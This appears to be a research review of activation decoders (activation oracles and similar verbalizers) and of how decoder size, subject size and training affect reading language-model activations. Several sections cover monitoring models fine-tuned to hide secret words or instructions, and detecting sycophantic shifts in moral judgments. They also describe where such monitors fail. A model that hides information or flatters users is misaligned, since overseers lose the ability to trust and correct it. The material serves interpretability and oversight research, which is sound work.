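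The improvement also depends on the type of question. Scores for comprehension questions changed little with decoder size, while scores for factual questions changed more. The 14B decoder's lead was largest on factual questions and questions about the gist. This would make sense if a small decoder can already identify the topic and a larger one is better at distinguishing similar entities. But a larger model's general knowledge also helps most with guessing on factual questions. Calculating usable information requires each decoder's loss without the activation, which the paper doesn't report by decoder size.

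The adapter and the LoRA matrices also grow with the decoder. The adapter's output has to match the width of the decoder's vectors, which is 1,024 numbers for Qwen3-0.6B and 5,120 for Qwen3-14B. With the default design, the adapter has about 59 million parameters for the smallest decoder and about 800 million for the largest. In a separate comparison with the 4B decoder, the version with four times as many LoRA parameters had a loss about 0.04 lower than similar versions, although some other settings also differed. That is about half the gain from moving to the 8B decoder, so part of the apparent effect of decoder size may come from having more parameters to train.

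The decoders may not come from the same release, either. Another table in the paper repeats the 4B decoder's results and lists it as Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version from July 2025, while the names of the 8B and 14B decoders have no date. If the 4B decoder is a newer version with better instruction training, that could help explain why the 8B decoder gained so little over it.

The results also stop at 14 billion parameters. The appendix lists training settings for a 32-billion-parameter decoder, but the paper gives no scores for it.

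### The 14B decoder against Llama itself

With Llama reading its own activations, UAV scored 0.286 on ROUGE-L and 0.379 on BERTScore. Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher on Llama's activations, at 0.296 and 0.388. The comparison would be unfair if the two had read different layers. The paper doesn't state the layer for Llama's own run, but the default is layer 27, and the paper lists no change of layer for that run among its exceptions to the default settings.

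The lead is small, and the paper reports no significance test for it. If its uncertainty is similar to that of the comparison between Llama and Qwen3-4B, the lead is borderline significant.

Another reason for doubt is that Qwen3-14B wrote the reference answers, so the 14B decoder was in effect learning to reproduce its own phrasing. With a lead of about 0.01, even a slight advantage in wording could matter, and it could also account for some of the 14B decoder's lower loss. Reference answers from an unrelated model would remove this problem.

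Taken at face value, the result contradicts the strict form of the privileged access hypothesis, in which a model explains itself better than any other model with the same training. It also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' experiment, where a 70-billion-parameter Llama only matched an 8-billion-parameter one on the smaller model's features and did much worse on the smaller model's full activations.

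However, the two experiments used different tasks. UAV's questions are about the text given to the subject, so a decoder only has to recover enough of that text to answer them. Li and colleagues wanted descriptions of what directions in Llama's activation space represent, which depends much more on how Llama organizes that space.

The outside decoders were also trained very differently. Qwen3-14B trained on full activations through a nonlinear adapter, while the 70B Llama trained only on SAE features, through a single matrix for each layer. UAV's more extensive training leaves little misalignment for self-decoding to avoid. Llama decoding itself beats the 8B decoder but trails the 14B one, which suggests that the remaining advantage of self-decoding is smaller than the gain from one step up in decoder size.

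A larger decoder has helped less with questions about a model's behavior. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, a newer Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, to answer questions about its own conduct in a conversation. In one test, it had to say whether it had changed a moral judgment to please the user. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of the behavior gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. Qwen3.6-27B averaged 0.907 over five tests. Two larger models from other developers, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, were trained on the same data about Qwen3.6-27B but scored 0.684 and 0.647.

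These larger models read the conversation but received no activations, so they weren't decoders. Their training may also have lowered their scores, since an outside model that judged the same conversations without that training scored 0.828. The result shows that size alone didn't help an outside model learn another model's behavior from this data, but not how well a larger decoder would have done with the activations.

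### Is a larger subject easier to read?

A larger subject might be easier to read if each activation keeps more of the text, or if its representations are easier to translate. It might also be harder to read if it represents more distinctions than a small decoder can separate. To test the effect of subject size, the UAV researchers trained Qwen3-4B to read four subjects, each through its own adapter.

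| Subject | Validation loss | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | chrF | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.679 | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.272 | 0.354 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.639 | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.369 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.659 | 0.280 | 0.269 | 0.280 | 0.355 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.584 | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.306 | 0.377 |

Only the two Gemma models come from the same family. Between them, tripling the subject's size raised ROUGE-L by 0.003 and BERTScore by 0.001, too little to distinguish from chance, although the loss fell by 0.020. Across families, larger subjects were not always easier to read. Llama, with 8 billion parameters, was easier to read than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Yi, the largest, did best on every measure, but it is the only subject above 12 billion parameters, so its lead could come from its size or from something else about it.

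One possible explanation is the length of the activation vector. Activations have 2,560 numbers in Gemma-3-4B, 3,840 in Gemma-3-12B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7,168 in Yi-1.5-34B, and the models' scores follow the same order. A longer vector has more room for the text and also gives the adapter's first step more parameters. Four models are too few to establish this, but activation length, which usually grows with model size, could matter more than the parameter count.

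The choice of layer is another possible confound. When Qwen3-4B read its own activations from six different layers, the answers generally improved up to the middle and later layers, and layer 27 of 36 gave the best word overlap. The paper doesn't state which layers were used for Gemma and Yi. If layer 27 was used throughout, the activations came from 79% of the way through Gemma-3-4B but only 45% of the way through Yi.

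Training can also change how readable a model is without changing its size. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* trained Qwen3.6-27B to report on itself. Every other monitoring method tested then worked better on that model on average, including a decoder that read its activations. The paper suggests that the training may have made the model's representations easier to decode, but the model's behavior had also changed, and the experiments couldn't separate the two explanations.

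### When subject and decoder grow together

In self-decoding, the subject and decoder are the same size. *LatentQA* established the usual way to train such a decoder, using a dataset that pairs activations with questions and answers. In a typical example, the subject has a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate, and the decoder has to describe the assistant's tone from the activations. *LatentQA* reports that the method scales well with both the amount of data and model size. Because the subject and decoder grow together, the gain from model size could come from either or both.

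Karvonen and colleagues extended the method by training decoders, called Activation Oracles, on a wider range of tasks. The oracles also learned to answer yes-or-no questions about texts and to predict the words before or after a stretch of activations. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. Each oracle trained on about a million examples, with activations taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the subject model's layers.

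They insert an activation $v$ by adding it to the vector $h$ that the decoder already has at the placeholder, after its second layer:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the existing one, so activations from different layers all arrive at a suitable strength.

*Activation Oracles* trains decoders, which it calls oracles, for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Most of its main tests use only one or two of these models, so the scores can't be compared by size. In one test, Gemma had learned to hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, the oracle for the 70B Llama identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best such method. The higher score on Llama may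 only mean that the second task is easier.

The PersonaQA test covered all four subject models. The experimenters fine-tuned each subject on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the subject only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favorite food or sport. The oracles had trained on the original models and had never seen the biographies. Karvonen and colleagues report about 14% accuracy for the open models, up from about 5% without training, and don't single out the 70B model as better. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but Anthropic hasn't published its size, and its oracle's training differed in several details. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that Haiku may have learned the biographies differently.

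The low scores may partly reflect the models being read. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but scored near chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. If a model doesn't reliably recall a person's favorite food when it reads their name, the activation may not contain that information, in which case a larger decoder couldn't recover it.

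*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) applies the method to Qwen3.6-27B, using the same mix of data and a similar recipe, and reports a validation loss comparable to that of the Qwen3-8B oracle. More than tripling the size of both the decoder and the model being read therefore brought no obvious gain. But the two Qwen models have different architectures. In Qwen3.6-27B, three quarters of the layers that mix information between tokens use a newer mechanism in place of standard attention. The original code would have left those layers without LoRA, so the researchers had to extend it. A recipe that suits an older model can easily be a poor fit for a newer one, which would hide any benefit of size.

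Choi, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, a research lab, trained a different oracle for Qwen3.6-27B as part of work on scaling the method to trillion-parameter models. According to *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, this oracle was trained to predict behavior and reconstruct the input text. It averaged 0.796 on the five tests of conduct, slightly below the 0.828 of the outside model that only read the conversation. This result covers only one model size, so it can't show a trend.

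### Gains without a larger model

Researchers have improved decoders substantially without making them larger. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed how the Qwen3-8B oracle was trained. Its average score on AObench, a set of evaluations they built, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

The largest single gain came from replacing the LatentQA questions with better ones, which raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. To produce the new questions, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the subject's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but one that the activations might already answer. In a separate test, replacing ordinary web text with the subject's own writing in the prediction task raised the score to 0.274.

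Changing the layers also helped. Reading layer 22 instead of layer 18 added 0.025, and reading layers 21 to 25 together brought the gain to about 0.05. Reading more token positions helped a lot on some tasks. When the decoder had to explain why the subject was about to abandon a line of reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50. With about 20 positions, it matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text. The decoder also made false claims less often as it read more positions.

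These gains are hard to compare directly with those from size because the tests differ. Bauer and colleagues call the improvement in capability marginal and say the main benefit is that the decoder is less vague and easier to use. Still, we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing two oracles that also differ in layers, positions or data.

The scoring rule can also affect whether a larger decoder appears better. On a test for flattery, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, because it nearly always answered "no". But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was the right answer, so its AUROC was 0.83. If a larger decoder were only less biased toward "no", its accuracy would rise even though it read the activations no better.

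Data may matter as much as decoder size in UAV as well. With about half the question-answer pairs, the loss was around 1.843, compared with 1.639 for Qwen3-4B reading Llama with all of them. If both figures come from the same pair of models, which the paper doesn't make clear, halving the data raised the loss by 0.204, more than the 0.134 difference between the 4B and 14B decoders.

However, a decoder with lower loss doesn't always read activations better. Bauer and colleagues found that loss on predicting nearby words fell predictably with more training, but they warn that the decoder may just be learning surface patterns of text. The same caution applies to comparing loss across decoder sizes, since larger language models are generally better at predicting text.

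In UAV, the larger decoder took more than twice as much compute to train. One pass through both stages of training took 33.6 GPU-hours when Gemma-3-12B read its own activations, and 14.3 when Qwen3-4B read them. The paper reports that validation loss was 0.059 higher with the smaller decoder, but Gemma and Qwen split answers into different tokens, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable.

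### An experiment that would separate the effects

To separate the effects of subject and decoder size, researchers would need to vary each while holding the other fixed. Here are the ROUGE-L scores that UAV provides for Qwen3 decoders reading other families:

| Subject | 0.6B decoder | 4B decoder | 8B decoder | 14B decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | | 0.266 | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.239 | 0.274 | 0.283 | 0.296 |
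| Gemma-3-12B | | 0.269 | | |
| Yi-1.5-34B | | 0.299 | | |

Nine of the sixteen cells are empty. If $s_{ij}$ is the score when decoder $j$ reads subject $i$, a simple way to describe the full grid is

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of the subject, $b_j$ is the effect of the decoder, and $c_{ij}$ is whatever depends on the particular combination. The filled row gives some idea of $b$ and the filled column some idea of $a$, but together they can't reveal $c$. A small decoder might fall further and further behind a large one as the subject grows, or the gap might stay the same. That matters a great deal for anyone who wants to read a very large model with a smaller decoder.

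A better grid would take both subjects and decoders from one family with several sizes and similar training, such as Qwen3. On the diagonal, each model would decode itself, and comparing those cells with the ones around them would show how much a model gains from reading itself. The diagonal cells should use an adapter like all the others, so that self-decoding doesn't also benefit from skipping the translation. Repeating the grid with subjects from a second family would show whether the pattern is specific to Qwen3.

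Every cell in the grid should use the same texts, questions and number of token positions, with reference answers from a model outside the grid. The researchers should choose the best layer for each subject and the best learning rate for each cell, then repeat the training with several random seeds. They should also train each decoder without activations, because the difference in loss would estimate how much usable information the decoder gets from the activations.

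At UAV's rates, a 4B decoder running for the maximum number of passes would take about 160 GPU-hours per cell. Larger decoders would take more, so one run of a four-by-four grid would probably take a few thousand GPU-hours, not counting tuning or repeated seeds.

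## Does a stronger decoder read the activation or supply its own knowledge?

Decoders both read the activation and supply their own knowledge, and an accuracy score doesn't show how much each contributes. In one experiment, decoders that had learned facts about invented people answered questions about them equally well whether or not the subject model had learned about those people. In another, decoders named secret words that they could have learned only from the activations. So far, experiments haven't measured how this balance changes with decoder size, but a larger decoder has more knowledge and guesses better, so its score is harder to interpret.

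### Three routes to a right answer

Suppose the subject model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". The decoder gets the activation at "Wales" and the question "Who was her husband?", and it correctly answers "Prince Charles".

The subject model may have retrieved the fact of the marriage while processing the name, leaving some information about Charles in the activation. In that case, the answer reflects information stored in the subject model, which is usually what researchers want to find.

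Another possibility is text inversion, in which the decoder reconstructs the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" from the activation, then answers as if it had read them. It has used the activation, but only to recover text the researcher already has.

The activation might also have conveyed no more than "a British royal woman". The decoder could then have supplied the husband from its parametric knowledge (the information stored in its weights). It would give the same answer even if the subject model contained no information about whom Diana married.

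Text inversion and parametric knowledge often work together. The reconstructed text provides the name, and the decoder's weights provide the husband.

### Why the doubt grows with the decoder

A decoder has expectations before it reads the activation. If $a$ and $b$ are two possible answers and $h$ is the activation, Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{p(a \mid h)}{p(b \mid h)} = \frac{p(h \mid a)}{p(h \mid b)} \times \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

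The last fraction is the decoder's prior odds, which come from its own knowledge. The fraction before it is the evidence from the activation.

In an invented example, every text is about either Diana or Catherine, who have both been Princess of Wales. Two decoders each get evidence from the activation that favors the right woman by 3 to 1. The small decoder starts with even odds, so it gives the right woman a probability of 75%. The large decoder has learned that Diana is the more common subject, so it starts at 9 to 1 in her favor. It gives Diana a probability of 96% when the text is about her, but gives Catherine only 25% when the text is about Catherine.

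If nine in ten texts are about Diana, the large decoder gives the right answer an average probability of 89%, compared with 75% for the small one, even though it reads the activation no better. It also does worse on the unusual texts, which matter most to a researcher looking for odd behavior in a model.

Running each decoder without the activation helps to separate the two effects. In another invented example, two decoders answer the same 100 questions:

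| Decoder | Right without the activation | Right with the activation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25 | 40 | 15 |
| Large | 50 | 60 | 10 |

The large decoder scores higher but gains less from the activation. However, it also had fewer wrong answers to correct. If the activation never turns a right answer into a wrong one, it corrects 15 of the small decoder's 75 wrong answers and 10 of the large decoder's 50, which is 20% in both cases. Neither the gain nor the share of wrong answers corrected supports the conclusion that the large decoder's 20-point lead comes from better reading.

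### Benchmarks that a model can pass by reading the text

Some published tests of decoders don't require activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. A different group trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama decoder. The paper defines privileged information as anything that someone can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

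In the main tests, each model read its own activations. The questions came from earlier work on decoders and asked for simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. As an input-only baseline, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, with no activations. An answer counted as right if the correct word appeared within 20 tokens. These are the results for Llama:

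| Fact | Questions | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Ordinary model, original text | Ordinary model, reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 79% | 31% | 82% | 82% |
| Food and its country | 36 | 45% | 21% | 58% | 59% |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 66% | 41% | 59% | 58% |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 84% | 73% | 76% | 76% |
| Maker of a product | 864 | 67% | 32% | 67% | 68% |
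| Constellation of a star | 176 | 41% | 28% | 43% | 42% |

Averaged over the six kinds of fact, the LatentQA decoder and the model with the original text both scored 64%. With Ministral, the decoder scored 61% and the model with the text scored 68%. Patchscopes did much worse, even though it had an attempt at every layer of the decoder and needed only one success. Its scores were also unstable. When the researchers ran the same Llama tests one after another instead of in parallel, its average rose from 38% to 49%.

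Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues expected a decoder with privileged information to beat the input-only baseline. That seems too demanding for this test, because the subject, the decoder and the baseline all started as the same model and so know roughly the same currencies and constellations. A decoder that reported the subject's knowledge perfectly would also tie with the baseline. The tie on these questions therefore can't distinguish a decoder that reads the activation from one that supplies its own knowledge.

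The LatentQA decoder beat the baseline on both questions about athletes. Some of that lead may come from its training to answer briefly, since an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before it reaches the answer.

To test whether text inversion was possible, the researchers trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct text from activations, using 8.8 million web passages. Given the activations at every token, it reproduced new texts almost word for word. An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text, and the last column of the table shows its results. Text inversion could therefore account for most of the LatentQA decoder's score.

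Reconstructing the input text explains less of the decoder's performance when the decoder gets a single activation, as in Patchscopes. Given only the last token's activation, the best inverter kept the form of the text but often changed the names. For example, it turned a phrase about a team moving to Pizza Hut Park into one about a move to the Emirates Stadium. Answers based on these reconstructions did better than Patchscopes on currencies (44% against 31%) but much worse on constellations (5% against 28%), though a better inverter might close that gap.

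### When the subject and the decoder know different things

A stricter test uses facts that the subject model knows and the decoder doesn't. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues created one called PersonaQA, in which the subject model learns six attributes of each invented person, such as a country and a favorite board game. Karvonen and colleagues later used it to test Activation Oracles.

In one version, the attributes were ones someone might guess from the person's name. The LatentQA decoder named the right country 72% of the time and the right board game 42% of the time. The researchers then shuffled the attributes among the people and trained another subject model on the new combinations. On this second model, the decoder's scores fell to 3% for countries and 1% for board games. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from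 the names.

In a third version, both the people and their attributes had made-up names, and every decoder scored zero on every attribute. This result is harder to interpret because, although the subject model had learned the facts, the decoder would have had to spell out words it had never seen. The activations may also have contained little information about the attributes. The researchers later trained a linear probe on a similar dataset with at most ten possible values for each attribute. The probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time, while random guessing would be right at least 10% of the time.

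The most direct evidence comes from training the decoder on the made-up facts. When the subject and the decoder had both learned them, LatentQA averaged 24% accuracy over the six attributes and Patchscopes averaged 35%. In a second test, the subject was an ordinary Llama that knew nothing about these people. A decoder that reported only the subject's knowledge would have scored zero, but LatentQA averaged 27% and Patchscopes 37%.

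Lucky guesses explain part of these scores, especially for Patchscopes, which gets many attempts. The averages come from separate tests, so the small differences between them mean little. But removing the subject model's knowledge did not lower the decoders' scores, which should have fallen if the decoders had been reading that knowledge.

The researchers also had Ministral read Llama's activations. A LatentQA decoder built on Ministral scored 0% to 20% on the six kinds of ordinary fact, while one built on Llama scored 41% to 84%. The researchers acknowledge that inadequate training may explain the low scores, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* has since had far more success across model families using a trained adapter. Ministral's answers were generally coherent even when they were wrong, so a coherent answer doesn't mean the translation worked.

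All of these decoders had about 8 billion parameters. The researchers leave open whether larger ones would report activations more or less faithfully.

### Activation Oracles on more realistic tasks

Many tests of Activation Oracles use subject models fine-tuned to hide something. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) instead tests the released oracles on ordinary Qwen3 models, mainly the 32-billion-parameter version.

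Many of the answers were too vague to check. The researchers asked about 77 points in 33 pieces of written reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic, and another language model judged 49.4% of the answers generic. For example, the oracle often answered that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any mathematics problem.

The oracle's specific answers often contained invented details. For a problem about arranging plates in a circle, its answer described the model as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For one about ice cubes in a frying pan, its answer mentioned fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens. The plates answer has the right kind of mathematics but the wrong objects, so the oracle may have picked up a little information from the activation and filled in the rest from a familiar textbook problem.

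The researchers then designed three tasks in which reconstructing nearby text wouldn't help. In one, the subject had to solve an arithmetic problem without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the result just before the subject gave it. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", whether the correct result was 138 or −8,369. The researchers note that the correct result may have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but they did not check this.

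In another task, a hint about the user's preference had changed the subject's answer to a moral question, but the subject's reasoning never mentioned the hint. The oracle had to distinguish these responses from ones written without a hint. Given the whole response, it reached an AUROC of 0.60, although the summary at the top of the post gives about 0.55. The comparison used only 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without. A probe reached 0.77, but that score is from its own training data.

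The last task used puzzles with a missing piece of information, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers took 54 neutral phrases from the subject's reasoning on the complete puzzles and inserted them unchanged into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The oracle reported missing information 59% of the time for the complete puzzles and 57% for the incomplete ones, and it gave the same answer for 53 of the 54 phrases. It almost never identified what was missing. The activations should have differed because the earlier text did, but the oracle's answers depended almost entirely on the words it was reading.

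The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why the subject was about to reconsider its reasoning. Across 2,300 such moments, about 10% of its answers were both correct and specific. Excluding those that another model could produce from the preceding text left about 5%.

To see where the good answers came from, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to give the subject a different reason for doubt, but left the words whose activations the oracle read unchanged. In one case, the original reasoning used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked only the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to doubts beyond the last digit. Its answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time the new answer repeated a word from just before the words whose activations it read, which text inversion would also produce.

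The oracle's own knowledge caused a different problem in tests on Chinese models that give false answers about politically sensitive topics. The oracle was a fine-tuned Qwen model, so its weights already contained the censored facts. It answered at least as well without activations. Fine-tuning may simply have made it more likely to discuss these topics.

Some results suggest that the oracle was reading the activations. A very weak vector added to the subject's activations nudged it toward talking like a pirate, and the oracle detected this before another language model could detect any change in the text. The oracle also predicted neighboring words better than a model that saw only the same tokens. It chose the right explanation for a change in reasoning on 66% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 47% for a model given the tokens, but there were only 15 questions.

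A workshop version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends testing future oracles on tasks where text inversion can't help and running them without activations as standard checks. It treats the failures as a problem with current oracles that better training could probably fix.

### Better training and agreement among samples

Bauer and colleagues tried to fix these problems with the new questions, layers and training texts that raised their average score. They also doubled the strength at which the activation enters the decoder. Their specificity score, where chance is 0, rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Their score for avoiding invented details fell at first. They attribute this to the new questions, which made the answers more specific and their errors easier to detect. The score then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% as they added the other changes.

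They also dispute the result on hidden hints, because a bias toward answering "no" hid the original oracle's ability on their own flattery test. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Jakkli and colleagues also reported AUROC, which such a bias shouldn't affect. The two tests used different prompts and probably models of different sizes, and either difference could matter.

One of Bauer and colleagues' tests addresses text inversion directly by giving the oracle activations from identical words in different contexts and checking whether its answers differ in meaning. The oracle did significantly better on this test with their new training. But they also trained a model on the same task with the full preceding text instead of activations, and in one early run it performed about as well as the oracle. They were too unsure of the run to treat it as strong evidence. If the result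 held up, an oracle would still be useful for finding out what a particular activation contains, but for monitoring a model's behavior it would have no advantage over reading the text.

An easier way to reduce invented details is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that recur. In a test where the subject model hides a secret word, the oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues required at least eight of ten samples to agree, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right. Only 19.4% of the cases met that requirement, so a researcher would get no answer for the rest.

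Agreement among samples works well here because the decoder isn't already biased toward the right word. With ordinary facts, the samples could agree because of the decoder's prior knowledge instead. A decoder that strongly associates "Princess of Wales" with Diana will name Diana in most of its samples, even when the text is about Catherine. A larger decoder with stronger associations might produce more consistent samples without reading the activation any better.

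### Can a decoder tell when it is right?

A confidence score is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The researchers sort the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g=1}^{10} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g \rvert$$

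where $n_g$ is the number of answers in group $g$ and $N$ is the total.

The secret-word task, which has 20 possible words, rules out the usual confounds. The word isn't in the surrounding text, so text inversion can only lead to a wrong answer. Without activations, the oracle's input is the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

The table shows results for four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each figure. The forced-choice answer is the word, out of 20, to which the oracle assigns the highest probability. Agreement is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the most common answer.

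| Oracle | Right, own words | Right, forced choice | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement | ECE, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

All four oracles did far better than 5%, so they must have used the activations. An oracle can therefore report something it didn't know about the subject, at least when the answer is an ordinary word such as "blue" or "ship", and this limits what we can conclude from the failures on PersonaQA. But Jakkli and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning a model to hide a secret may leave an unusually strong signal in its activations. An ordinary model's knowledge may be harder to read.

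Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B output "100" on nearly every sample, and Qwen3.6-27B gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

The oracles also had more information than their written answers contained. Nearly all their wrong answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic, such as "secret" or "password". In those cases, forced choice found the right word 32% to 48% of the time. A vague answer therefore doesn't prove that the decoder failed to read the activation. But forced choice needs a list of possible answers, and someone looking for an unknown problem in a model won't have one.

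The larger oracles weren't consistently better. With forced choice, the 27-billion-parameter oracle was less accurate than the smaller one in both families. The subject models were larger too, and the oracles read different layers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decoder size.

Even perfect calibration would not show whether an answer came from the activation or from the decoder's own knowledge, because calibration measures only how well confidence matches accuracy. A decoder that learned in training whom Diana married can be confident, correct and well calibrated without having read anything about the marriage in the activation.

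### Removing parts of the Universal Activation Verbalizer

Most of the scores for decoders of different sizes come from *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV), so it matters how much those decoders rely on the activation. UAV tests this by removing or scrambling parts of the system.

| Version | What the decoder has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decoder | No adapter and no LoRA | Poor, especially on facts |
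| Random adapter | Soft tokens from an untrained adapter, no LoRA | No improvement |
| First-stage adapter | Soft tokens from an adapter trained to reconstruct text, no LoRA | A modest improvement |
| LoRA alone | Fine-tuning on questions and answers, but no soft tokens | Much better on comprehension, still weak on facts and gist |
| Full system | Trained adapter and LoRA | Best on facts and gist |

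The full system's advantage over the LoRA alone is good evidence that the system gets facts from the activation. On comprehension questions, a good part of the score seems to come from learning what answers usually look like. A question about a movie review, for example, has only a few likely answers, which a decoder can learn without reading any activation.

The LoRA-only test may exaggerate how much the activation contributes. The LoRA learned to work with soft tokens, so removing them gives the decoder unfamiliar input. A fairer comparison would train a LoRA without activations from the start.

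Another control in the paper trains the system on mismatched pairs, in which each activation comes from a different text than the answer. This system sees the usual kind of input and can learn the usual kind of answer, but it can't learn which answer goes with which activation. Its score would be a better estimate of what guessing can achieve, but the researchers don't discuss its result alongside the others.

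The judges' marks also suggest that the decoder partly reads the activation and partly guesses. Far more of its factual answers were at least partly right about the topic than about the details, for which the average mark was below 2 out of 5. When asked for the gist of a text, the decoder got the topic even partly right in only 8% to 16% of its answers, so it doesn't identify topics reliably either.

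If the activation narrows down the possibilities and the decoder picks a likely one, we would expect answers with the right topic but wrong details. Poor alignment or details missing from the activation would produce the same pattern. The judges could mark answers from the LoRA alone to show how many points a decoder gets by guessing.

None of these controls can distinguish recovering the input text from reading the subject model's own knowledge. UAV's adapter is trained to reconstruct text, and its questions are about that text. When asked which country Bacqueville is in, the decoder could recover the commune's name from the activation and supply "France" from its own knowledge. The researchers also don't report the controls for each decoder size, so we can't tell whether the 14-billion-parameter decoder gains more from the activation than the 4-billion-parameter one.

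### A four-cell test

A test of whether larger decoders read better should sort its questions by which model knows the answer. The researchers would first ask each model directly, with several wordings, and keep only texts that don't contain the answer. Each question then belongs in one of four cells:

| | Decoder knows the fact | Decoder doesn't know the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Subject knows the fact** | A right answer could come from either model. | A right answer comes from the activation or from luck. |
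| **Subject doesn't know the fact** | A right answer comes from the decoder's knowledge or from luck. | A right answer comes from luck or from a clue in the question. |

Most existing benchmarks use facts that both models have learned, which is the least informative case. Right answers are evidence of reading when only the subject has learned the fact, as in the secret-word task. When only the decoder has learned it, as with the ordinary Llama and the made-up people, right answers show how much the decoder adds, and the best response would be that the activation doesn't contain the fact. Facts that neither model has learned provide the baseline for guessing.

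Let $r_S$ be the share of right answers when only the subject knows, $r_D$ the share when only the decoder knows, and $r_0$ the share when neither does. Then

$$\text{reading} = r_S - r_0, \qquad \text{supplying} = r_D - r_0$$

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that as a decoder grows from 4 to 70 billion parameters, the points it earns by reading the activation stay at 20, while the points it earns from its own knowledge rise from 10 to 40. The larger decoder would score higher on an ordinary benchmark only because it supplied more of its own knowledge. If the points from reading rose and the points from its own knowledge stayed the same, the larger decoder would be better at reading activations.

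A low reading score would still be ambiguous, since a fact may be stored in the subject model's weights but missing from the activation at the position the decoder reads. Training a probe on the same activations would help check whether they contain the fact. The answers should also be ordinary words, so that the decoder doesn't have to spell names that weren't in its training data.

Facts the two models disagree on would be even more useful. If the subject has learned that an invented person comes from Peru and the decoder has learned that the same person comes from Norway, the decoder's answer shows which model's knowledge it used. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest a similar test, using inputs to which the two models respond differently.

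The cell for facts that only the subject has learned becomes harder to fill as the decoder grows, because a large decoder has already learned most of what a small subject has. To fill it, researchers can fine-tune the subject on invented facts or use events from after the decoder's training data ends. Invented facts are easier to control, but fine-tuning may make them unusually easy to read from the activations. Recent events avoid that problem, though a decoder with broad knowledge may guess some of them.

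## Can interpretation keep up when the newest models are stronger than their decoders?

Interpretation may be able to keep up, but the hardest case, where a weaker decoder has to describe reasoning that it couldn't follow itself, is still largely untested. Small decoders can answer simple questions about activations from models several times their size, but these questions mostly concern short texts that the small decoders could understand by themselves.

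Someone studying an older model can read its activations with a stronger model, but a company that has just trained the most capable model has no stronger one. It can use a weaker decoder, have the model read its own activations, or use a related model, such as an earlier version. The need for decoders may also grow as models improve. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* cites 2026 work by OpenAI as evidence that models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor as they become more capable, which would make it more important to read their activations.

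### OpenAI's neuron study

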